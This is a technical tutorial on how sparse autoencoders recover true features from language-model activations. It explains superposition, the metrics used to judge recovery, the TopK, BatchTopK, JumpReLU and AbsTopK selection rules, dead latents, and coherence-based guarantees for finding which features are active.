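# Top-k selection and the recovery of true features in sparse autoencoders

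## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to recover a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, use SAEs mostly on the internal activity of language models. They work from the hypothesis that each vector of this activity really is a sum of a few meaningful directions. If that is right, training might find those directions. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as finding them, since an SAE can learn the right directions but give them the wrong weights, or the reverse.

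### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation, and the next layer computes its own vectors from these. In large language models, a single number in an activation seems rarely to track a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out an explanation that others had suggested earlier. On this account, a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A network can then use more directions than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

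A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d for any fixed tolerance, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and it does less harm when few features are active at once.

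Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a regular pentagon.

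Suppose the pentagon's features are numbered 1 to 5 in order around it, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and only features 1 and 2 are active, each with strength 1. The inner product of the activation with direction 1 is 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The inner products for the three inactive features are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.62, so the two largest values still identify the active features.

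Now let features 1 and 3 be active instead. Their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2. Feature 2 is inactive but has the largest inner product (0.62), while features 1 and 3 have 0.19 each. No method could tell from this vector which features were active, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same vector.

Sparsity can remove this kind of ambiguity, but how much is needed depends on how the features are arranged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Dark red (one third red alone) and a salmon colour (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) land on the same point. If a colour may mix at most two of the three, however, every point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture. Allowing at most two active features therefore removes the ambiguity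 for the three features in the triangle, but not for the five in the pentagon.

### The generating model

The guess about activations fits in one line:

x = Dz + ε

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers. D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column, called an atom, for each of the m features. Each atom is a unit vector in its feature's direction. Under superposition, m is larger than d. The code z holds one coefficient per feature. On any given input, nearly all the coefficients are zero, and k is the number that are nonzero. The set of features with nonzero coefficients is the support. The noise term ε is everything in the activation that the features do not account for. Most work on sparse autoencoders also takes the coefficients to be nonnegative, so that a feature is either absent or present to some degree.

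For a language model this equation is a hypothesis, and it is probably incomplete. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes quantities that seem to occupy more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. There is also no agreed definition of a feature in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Within the equation, however, a feature is defined as a column of D together with its coefficient.

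### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse this process without access to D or z. It has its own hidden units, called latents, and processes an activation in three steps.

The encoder computes a = W(x − b) + c, where W is a learned matrix with one row per latent and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of a is the score of one latent.

A selection step then keeps a few of the scores and sets the others to zero. The result is the learned code, ẑ. Common selection rules include TopK and JumpReLU.

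The decoder multiplies ẑ by the learned dictionary D̂, whose columns are the learned atoms, and adds the offset back: x̂ = D̂ẑ + b. Each latent therefore has a row of W, used to compute its activation, and a column of D̂, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. These two vectors need not point in the same direction.

Training adjusts W, D̂, b and c to minimize the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Some designs add a penalty that grows with the size of the code, while designs whose selection rule already fixes the number of active latents omit it. Some designs also add a term to reactivate unused latents. The dictionaries can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every activation dimension, on Gemma-2-2B,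 a small open model from Google.

The loss does not include the true dictionary D, so any match between D̂ and D arises only because the true directions give the lowest loss when reconstructing the data with few latents.

### Support, coefficients, dictionary

Recovering the support means finding which features are active on an input, and recovering the coefficients means finding how strongly each one is active. Both problems concern a single activation and can be posed when the dictionary D is known. Recovering the dictionary means finding the feature directions themselves, which takes many activations. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) makes the same distinction between choosing a sparse code in a given dictionary and learning the dictionary from training data.

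Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. In the pentagon with features 1 and 2 active, the two largest inner products give the right support, but each is 31% too high as a coefficient. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study support recovery alone, and they restrict coefficients to 0 or 1 because interference would make a small enough coefficient undetectable. Knowing the dictionary does not determine the code either, as features 1 and 3 of the pentagon show. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

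Part of the dictionary is beyond recovery on any amount of data. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of the features and S a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones. Then

Dz = (D Pᵀ S)(S P z)

because the shuffles cancel and so do the signs. The right-hand side is a different dictionary with a different code, equally sparse, and it produces the same activation. Order is therefore pure convention: latent 17 has no reason to match feature 17. The same trick works with lengths, since one can double an atom and halve its coefficient, and fixing every atom at length 1 closes that gap. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) accordingly defines a sparse coding as unique when any other is the same up to one reordering and rescaling.

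Whether the data determine an atom's sign depends on the coefficients. If the coefficients can be positive or negative, flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients together changes nothing, so the sign cannot be recovered. If they must be nonnegative, this flip is not allowed, and the data determine the sign. The nonnegativity constraint is a drawback when a feature runs in two directions along one axis. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of sentiment, which runs from negative to positive. A nonnegative code has to split that axis between two latents with opposite atoms or lose one side of it.

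### Measures

Explained variance scores the reconstruction. It compares the squared error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over inputs. Perfect reconstruction gives 1 and guessing the average gives 0. The true features do not enter the formula, so anyone can compute it on any activations.

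The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the learned dictionary matches the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes it from the absolute cosine similarity between every learned atom and every true feature direction. It pairs atoms with features one to one to maximize the total similarity, and the MCC is the average similarity over these pairs.

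The MCC's one-to-one rule prevents a single atom from counting as the match for several features. An older measure, used in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, allows this because it matches each feature to its most similar atom. Suppose two features lie 20 degrees apart in a plane, with one atom midway between them and a second atom perpendicular to the first atom. The older measure gives 0.98, which wrongly suggests that each feature has its own atom, while the MCC gives 0.58. However, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that cosine scores become hard to interpret when the true directions overlap strongly, and compares methods only at the same level of overlap.

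The MCC averages over only as many pairs as the smaller list allows, so with 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, 12,288 features go unmatched without lowering the score. It also ignores signs, so an atom that points exactly opposite to a feature scores 1, although a nonnegative code could never use that atom to represent that feature. Scores from spaces of different dimension are not directly comparable, because two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.64 in a plane and about 0.03 in 768 dimensions.

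Precision, recall and F1 measure how well the support is recovered, one latent at a time. Each latent is matched to the feature its atom most resembles and treated as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 60 of them and on 20 others, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the average over latents, so here too a feature without a latent does not lower the dictionary's score. None of these measures accounts for the size of the coefficients.

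### Good reconstruction, wrong directions

Suppose two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active on every input, with positive coefficients that vary independently. An autoencoder has two latents, can use both on each input, and has atoms (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each atom is 37 degrees away from the nearest feature. Every activation is a positive combination of the two atoms. For example, (1, 1) is 5 times each atom, and (2.6, 1.2) is 10 times the first plus 9 times the second. A linear encoder can compute these coefficients exactly, so the squared error is zero and explained variance is 1. Both features and both latents are active on every input, so F1 is also 1. However, the coefficients are several times too large, and the MCC is 0.8, not much above its value for random directions in a plane.

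An input with only one active feature, such as (1, 0), would distinguish the two dictionaries, because the wrong one needs two latents to reconstruct it and the right one needs only one. If the selection step allowed a single latent, the wrong dictionary would lose 36% of the vector's squared length and the right one would lose nothing. Sparsity can therefore favour the true directions, but only if the data contain inputs on which the wrong directions require extra latents or leave extra error, and only if the autoencoder has no spare latents to make up the difference. The second condition failed in Conjecture's toy data when the penalty on the code was too weak, and the autoencoder reached low reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly.

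Korznikov and colleagues found, at larger scale and with the sparsity set correctly, that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while recovering few of the true features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with an average of 20 active per input, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and the same average of 20 active. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; for one of them, only 3 features had an atom with cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

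These data had no noise, so the true dictionary with the true codes would have scored 100%. The 67% score was therefore poor, but only someone who knew how the data were made could tell.

Training a language model doesn't produce a list of its features, and its activations come without the true D or z, so we can't compute MCC or F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead generate synthetic activations for which both are known. They fix 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, draw which features fire on each input (34 on average) and how strongly, and add them up to get an activation. They treat recovering these features as a lower bar, since an autoencoder that fails when the linear model holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because the result carries over only as far as real activations resemble the synthetic ones, which nobody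 can check directly.

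## The selection rules and what each one computes

The encoder gives every latent a score, and the selection rule uses the scores to determine which latents are active and what coefficient each active latent passes to the decoder. Rules differ in how they determine both, in how a researcher sets L0 (the average number of active latents per input), and in which weights receive a gradient from a given input.

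Two short score vectors show most of the differences between the rules. Suppose an autoencoder has four latents, whose scores are (3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.2) on input A and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0) on input B. Suppose also that its atoms are perpendicular and that using every score as a coefficient would reconstruct both activations perfectly. The squared error of a rule is then the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the code it produces.

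| Rule | Code for A | Code for B | Active latents, A + B | Squared error, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | (3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 4 + 3 | 0 |
| Soft thresholding at 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 3 + 1 | 1.14 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) | 2 + 2 | 1.05 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 3 + 1 | 0.14 |
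| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | (3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 3 + 1 | 0.14 |

Apart from ReLU alone, every rule here has an L0 of 2, yet the errors differ by a factor of eight.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used it in the autoencoders they trained on a small language model in 2023. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used that design as their baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

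On its own, ReLU is a weak filter. Interference often leaves the latent of an absent feature with a small positive score, and ReLU passes it on. Training therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which is the L1 norm of the code:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + … + ẑₘ)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they penalise the sum of the coefficients, which does have a slope.

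The drawback is that the sum also depends on how large the coefficients are. For a latent with score a whose atom is perpendicular to the others, the best coefficient z minimises (a − z)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2, or z = 0 if a is below λ/2. This is soft thresholding, and λ = 1 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table. A trained autoencoder can subtract λ/2 by lowering the offset c, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero.

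The lost 0.5 is shrinkage. It removes 17% of the largest score on A, half of the 1.0 score, and 56% of the only score that survives on B. In the table, soft thresholding selects the same latents as JumpReLU, so all of its extra error comes from their coefficients. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that lowering the offset enough to silence false positives also lowers the coefficients of the features that are really present.

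Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder, keeping the set of active latents on each input, and searching for the nonnegative coefficients that minimized reconstruction error. For ReLU autoencoders, the best coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's. For TopK autoencoders, the differences were smaller and had no consistent direction. Refitting the coefficients reduced the error of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents fire and from the dictionary.

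During training, each active latent receives a gradient from the reconstruction error and a constant downward push from the penalty, while inactive latents receive neither. Doubling the atoms' lengths and halving the coefficients halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, designers either fix the atoms at length 1 or weight each coefficient by the length of its atom.

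With an L1 penalty, a researcher can't set L0 directly and must instead pick λ, train, and count the active latents afterwards. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six L1 weights, from 0.012 to 0.060, for its ReLU autoencoders, while for BatchTopK it sets k to 80 or 160. Gao and colleagues found that it is sometimes better to train with a weak penalty and apply TopK or a threshold afterwards than to train with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity.

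### TopK

TopK keeps the k largest scores on each input, passes them on unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, and L0 equals k. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, in case one of the k scores is negative, but this almost never matters at reasonable values of k.

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule for images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), which first circulated in 2013. They derived it from an iterative sparse coding method that picks k atoms, refits their coefficients by least squares, and uses the remaining error to revise the pick. The autoencoder makes only the first pick, and they proved that this is enough to recover the correct atoms when the atoms overlap little. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the rule to language models, training a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

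The error flows back only through the latents that TopK keeps. For a kept latent i with atom d̂ᵢ, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the score aᵢ is −2 d̂ᵢ · (x − x̂). On input A, the error x − x̂ is 1.0 times atom 3 plus 0.2 times atom 4. Latents 1 and 2 receive no gradient on their scores because their atoms are perpendicular to this error. Latent 3 could remove nearly all of the error, but it receives no gradient because TopK did not select it. The encoder therefore learns nothing from input A, while the decoder's gradient step moves atoms 1 and 2 towards atoms 3 and 4, mostly towards atom 3. A value of k that is too small can spoil a dictionary in this way.

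Using the same k for every input is hard to justify if the number of active features varies. Suppose k is 30. On an input with 50 active features, at least 20 go undetected however good the scores are. On an input with 10, if enough scores are positive, TopK fills the other 20 places with the largest remaining scores, which are interference or noise. Raising k helps on the first input but hurts on the second. In the table, TopK drops a score of 1.0 on A and keeps one of 0.3 on B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forcing exactly k latents on every token is probably not the best choice and that constraining the average would be better.

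They also found that the weights adapt to the k used in training. When they raised k after training, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. A fixed threshold applied after training worked as well as TopK only at an L0 below the trained k. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k latents and weighted by one eighth, fixed both problems but slightly increased the error at k.

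### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces TopK's limit of k active latents per input with an average of k per input across a training batch. The rule pools the scores of all n inputs in the batch, keeps the n × k largest and sets the others to zero. In one of the paper's settings, with 4,096 inputs per batch, 12,288 latents and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores. The kept scores pass on unchanged, and gradients flow through them as they do under TopK.

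If the batch contains only A and B and k = 2, BatchTopK keeps 3.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so A gets three latents and B gets one. Compared with TopK, which gives each input two latents, this adds 0.09 to the error on B and removes 1.00 from the error on A. These two changes account for the whole difference between the rules in the table.

TopK and BatchTopK can also be thought of as penalising each active latent. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to a separate penalty for each input (a Lagrange multiplier, in the terms of constrained optimisation), while BatchTopK uses the same penalty across the whole batch. Under TopK, the penalty on A is high enough to exclude a latent that would remove 1.00 of squared error, while the penalty on B is low enough to admit one that removes 0.09.

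Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in their autoencoders ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were beginning-of-text tokens, which carry little information.

Pooling makes the code of one input depend on the others in its batch. If an input with scores (2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.1) replaces B, the four largest scores become 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, so A keeps one latent instead of three, although its own activation has not changed. This dependence would make latents hard to interpret, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with one global threshold, the average of the smallest scores kept in each of many batches. If the smallest score kept is 0.9 in one batch and 0.7 in another, the threshold is 0.8. Each input's code then depends on that input alone, but L0 is no longer fixed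 and will drift from k if the new text differs from the training text.

On activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at the same average L0.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. It learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent during training, whereas a converted BatchTopK autoencoder uses one global threshold. The function predates its use in sparse autoencoders, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace its name to a 2019 paper on defending networks against attack. Their loss adds λ times the number of active latents to the squared error, so the penalty does not depend on the size of the coefficients.

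When atoms are perpendicular, keeping a latent with score a removes a² from the squared error and adds a penalty of λ, so keeping it lowers the total when a exceeds √λ. A penalty of 0.64 gives the threshold of 0.8 in the table. *AbsTopK* generalises this idea by showing that ReLU with an offset, JumpReLU and TopK each solve the same small problem of staying close to the scores while keeping the code sparse. The rules differ only in how they treat sparsity: ReLU penalises the sum of the coefficients, JumpReLU penalises the number of nonzero ones, and TopK caps that number.

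Learning the thresholds takes a trick. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.85, no score on A or B crosses it, so the loss stays the same. Once the threshold passes 0.9, B loses its only latent and the loss jumps. For any fixed batch the loss is a staircase in θ, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Averaged over all possible inputs, however, the staircase becomes a smooth curve, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

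slope with respect to θᵢ = (Rᵢ − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of latent i's scores at the threshold θᵢ, which measures how often a score falls very close to it. Rᵢ is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on inputs whose scores fall that close. Training lowers the threshold if Rᵢ is greater than λ and raises it if Rᵢ is smaller.

Training estimates this slope from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. The forward pass uses the true, discontinuous rule, and the backward pass uses a substitute slope inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator. The window was 0.001 wide in their runs, on activations rescaled to a standard size. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, and a wider one makes it more biased. The count of active latents contributes no gradient to the encoder's weights or the dictionary, which are trained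 only to reconstruct the activations.

Separate thresholds matter when features differ in strength. Suppose the latent for a faint feature scores about 0.6 when the feature is active and at most 0.1 otherwise, while the latent for a strong feature scores about 3 when the feature is active and up to 0.9 from interference alone. A single threshold of 1 always misses the faint feature, and a single threshold of 0.5 lets the interference through. Thresholds of 0.3 for the faint feature and 1.5 for the strong one avoid both errors. TopK and BatchTopK have the same problem as a single threshold because they rank raw scores from different latents against one another. Lowering the strong latent's offset would reduce its scores from interference, but it would also shrink its coefficient when the feature is active.

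Bussmann and colleagues consider having to find the right λ by trial and error a major drawback of JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described a remedy, penalising the squared relative distance between the number of active latents and a target. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains its JumpReLU autoencoders with targets of 80 and 160.

Comparisons between JumpReLU and the top-k rules have had mixed results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK, and five human raters found the latents about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both models they tested. On Gemma-2-2B, however, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK, except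 at the sparsest setting of 16 active latents. None of these tests shows which rule recovers true features best.

### AbsTopK

AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, with their signs intact. On A and B it gives the same codes as TopK, because neither contains a negative score. On (3.0, 1.2, −2.0, 0.2) with k = 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.2, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −2.0. As in TopK, gradients flow through the kept scores, and k sets L0.

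A rule that allows negative coefficients can select inactive features when the true coefficients are nonnegative. In the pentagon example with features 1 and 2 active, TopK selects the right pair, but AbsTopK with k = 2 selects the inactive feature 4 because its score of −1.62 has the largest absolute value.

The evidence from real models is mixed. *AbsTopK* reports that its rule reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU in experiments on four language models. Nelson and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than AbsTopK on both a language model and a vision model, and suggest that differences in training may explain the different results. In their experiments, AbsTopK still produced more stable dictionaries than TopK.

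### Dead latents

A latent that TopK never selects receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes it towards being selected. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their autoencoders died. ReLU autoencoders have the same problem, and they cite one from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents use computation without representing any feature.

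In their image experiments, Makhzani and Frey observed that when k is small from the start, the first few passes through the data assign individual units to groups of similar images, and later training reinforces those units while the others stay as they were. To prevent this, they started with a large k and reduced it. On images of handwritten digits, they lowered k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected early, and then held it at 15. Current schedules are much shorter. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the reduction ends after 1% of the training steps, or about 2,400 steps of 2,048 activations each.

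Gao and colleagues rely mainly on two other measures. They start each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its atom, though the two can diverge later. They also add an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. After the ordinary reconstruction, an error e = x − x̂ remains. From the dead latents, the method takes the 512 or so with the largest scores, uses them alone to build a reconstruction ê of that error, and adds

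α‖e − ê‖², with α usually 1/32

to the loss. On input A under TopK, e consists mostly of atom 3, so a dead latent whose score is high enough to be among the 512 receives a gradient that turns it towards that direction. The extra term makes training about 10% more expensive. With both measures in place, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. BatchTopK uses the same auxiliary loss.

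JumpReLU does not use an auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their autoencoders, defining a dead latent as one that fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. They were concerned about latents that fire too often. Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens than an older design did, and raters tend to find such latents harder to interpret. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but each one takes up a place in the code on a large share of inputs.

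### The rules in recent releases

The large public suites of trained autoencoders mostly use TopK or JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five of them. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the paper's own suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models use JumpReLU. None of the five uses BatchTopK, although it is common in research. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK, then switches to a global threshold.

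Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a more elaborate version of JumpReLU training. All thresholds start at 0.001, and the sparsity penalty grows from zero to full strength over the first 50,000 steps, so the code starts dense and becomes sparse, much as it does when k decreases. This sparsity penalty is quadratic around a target L0. A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often. JumpReLU allows this because its substitute slopes apply to each latent's firing rate separately. An aggressive setting of the second penalty left no latent active on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that training used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which makes nested parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own.

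The Qwen team at Alibaba kept closer to the 2024 recipe, using plain TopK and the auxiliary loss at a weight of 1/32. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its autoencoders.

Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 each use the same few L0 values for models of very different sizes. Qwen-Scope sets k to 50 or 100, whether the activations have 2,048 dimensions or 5,120. Gemma Scope 2 uses a target L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 or 150 at four selected layers, in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

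## When one pass of top-k finds the right features

Suppose we know the true dictionary D and only need to find which features are active in an activation x. A sparse autoencoder selects them in a single pass. Whether it selects the right ones depends on how large the interference between features is relative to their coefficients.

### Coefficient plus interference

Let each row of the encoder equal the matching atom, and leave out the offsets and the noise for now. Since x = Dz and every atom has length 1, the score of latent i is

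aᵢ = dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

with the sum over all j other than i. The first term is the coefficient. The sum is the interference, and each of the other active features contributes one term to it. Makhzani and Frey write the same split as z + Hz, where H is the matrix of overlaps between different atoms. H is zero only if the atoms are all perpendicular.

On a single input, TopK with the correct k selects the active features if and only if every active feature scores higher than every inactive one. This is also the condition for a threshold to separate the two groups, since any number between the smallest active score and the largest inactive score would work.

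A global threshold has to lie in that gap on every input, which can be impossible even if every input has a gap. Suppose feature 1 of the pentagon is active alone, at strength 3 on one input and 0.5 on another. On the first input its two neighbours score 0.93, so the threshold must be at least 0.93. That threshold misses feature 1 on the second input, where it scores 0.5, whereas top-1 selects the right feature on both. When the number of active features varies, a fixed k fails, but a global threshold can still work. For example, if feature 1 is active alone on one input and features 1 and 2 are active together on another, all at strength 1, any threshold between 0.31 and 1 handles both. From here on, k is the true number of active features on the input.

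JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so the condition applies to each latent separately. Across all inputs, a latent's lowest score when its feature is active must be higher than its highest score when its feature is inactive.

### The coherence theorem

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Makhzani and Frey used it to prove a simple guarantee for TopK. Let the k active coefficients be positive, with z₁ the largest and zₖ the smallest. If

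kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

then the k largest scores belong to the k active features.

To prove it, take an active feature first. Its own coefficient is at least zₖ. Each of the other k − 1 active features changes its score by at most μz₁, so its score is at least zₖ − (k − 1)μz₁. An inactive feature has no coefficient of its own and receives at most μz₁ from each of the k active features, so its score is at most kμz₁. The gap between any active score and any inactive score is therefore at least

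zₖ − (2k − 1)μz₁.

The condition gives zₖ ≥ 2kμz₁, which leaves a gap of at least μz₁. This is positive unless μ is zero, and in that case there is no interference and the gap is at least zₖ. ∎

The argument also works for AbsTopK, with signed coefficients, if we apply both inequalities to absolute values. Noise adds dᵢ · ε to each score. If |dᵢ · ε| ≤ η for every feature i, TopK still succeeds when the gap is more than 2η.

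If all active features have equal coefficients, the condition is k ≤ 1/(2μ). If the strongest active feature is r times as strong as the weakest, the limit falls to 1/(2rμ). At a coherence of μ = 0.05, the limit is 10 active features when they are equally strong, but only 2 when the strongest is five times as strong as the weakest.

One pass of top-k cannot always avoid errors when active features differ widely in strength. Suppose a feature of strength 10 and a feature of strength 1 are active, with perpendicular atoms, and a third, inactive feature overlaps the strong one by 0.2 and the weak one not at all. The inactive feature scores 2 and the weak active one scores 1, so top-2 selects the strong feature and the inactive one, and misses the weak one.

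The rest of the cost comes from the proof, which treats all k features as if they were as strong as the strongest. Adding up the actual coefficients instead gives the condition

2μ(z₁ + … + zₖ) < (1 + μ)zₖ.

With one feature of strength 10 and seven of strength 1, the original theorem requires a coherence of at most 1/160, while this version requires less than 1/33. If all eight features had strength 1, this version would require less than 1/15.

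How small can the coherence be? The Welch bound gives a floor:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

To prove this, let G = DᵀD be the m × m matrix of inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its trace is m. Its rank is at most d, so its squared trace is at most d times the sum of its squared entries. That sum is therefore at least m²/d. The diagonal entries contribute m, so the average square of the other m(m − 1) entries is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest of these entries in absolute value is at least the square root of that average.

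*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same floor applies even to an encoder with separate weights, with rows that differ from the atoms, as long as each latent responds with strength 1 to its own feature.

When m is much larger than d, the lower bound on coherence is close to 1/√d, so the coherence theorem cannot guarantee recovery of more than about √d/2 active features.

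### Whether training makes a dictionary incoherent

Makhzani and Frey also argued from their theorem that when training has driven the reconstruction error to zero, the top-k step must be finding the support, so the learned dictionary must be "sufficiently incoherent". This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem shows that low coherence is sufficient for finding the support, but not that it is necessary.

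The theorem's limit on coherence is sufficient but not necessary. For k = 1 it requires a coherence of at most 0.5, while the pentagon has a coherence of 0.81, because atoms that are not neighbours have an inner product of −0.81. Yet if the data have one active feature per input, an autoencoder with these five atoms reconstructs every activation exactly. Top-1 finds a single active feature in any dictionary of distinct unit-norm atoms, because two different unit vectors always have an inner product below 1.

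The inference also depends on the encoder and decoder sharing their weights, which Makhzani and Frey assumed and current autoencoders do not do. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a counterexample with separate weights in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They start from a set of nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, plus two spare ones, p and q. Each atom is the feature's own vector plus λ times p, and each encoder row is the same vector plus λ times q. With λ = 3, any two atoms have a cosine of about 0.9 because they share the large p component. The encoder rows are nearly perpendicular to p, so the interference stays small and a linear readout recovers every sparse code to within a small error. Reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when all the atoms point in nearly the same direction, though this construction needs a larger dimension.

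Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released weight matrices from trained models. Of these, 24 were sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 came from ordinary layers of a language model. For each matrix, they computed the number of active features at which some feature can no longer be detected with any linear score and threshold. All 40 reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a set of random directions of the same size.

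As a control, they compared autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a language model and on a copy of it with random weights. In all ten pairs of layers they compared, the autoencoders trained on the random copy had almost as little interference as random directions. So the extra overlap seems to come from what the language model has learned, and training an autoencoder does not by itself remove it. The failure point is for the worst feature in each dictionary on its worst inputs, so ordinary inputs may be much easier.

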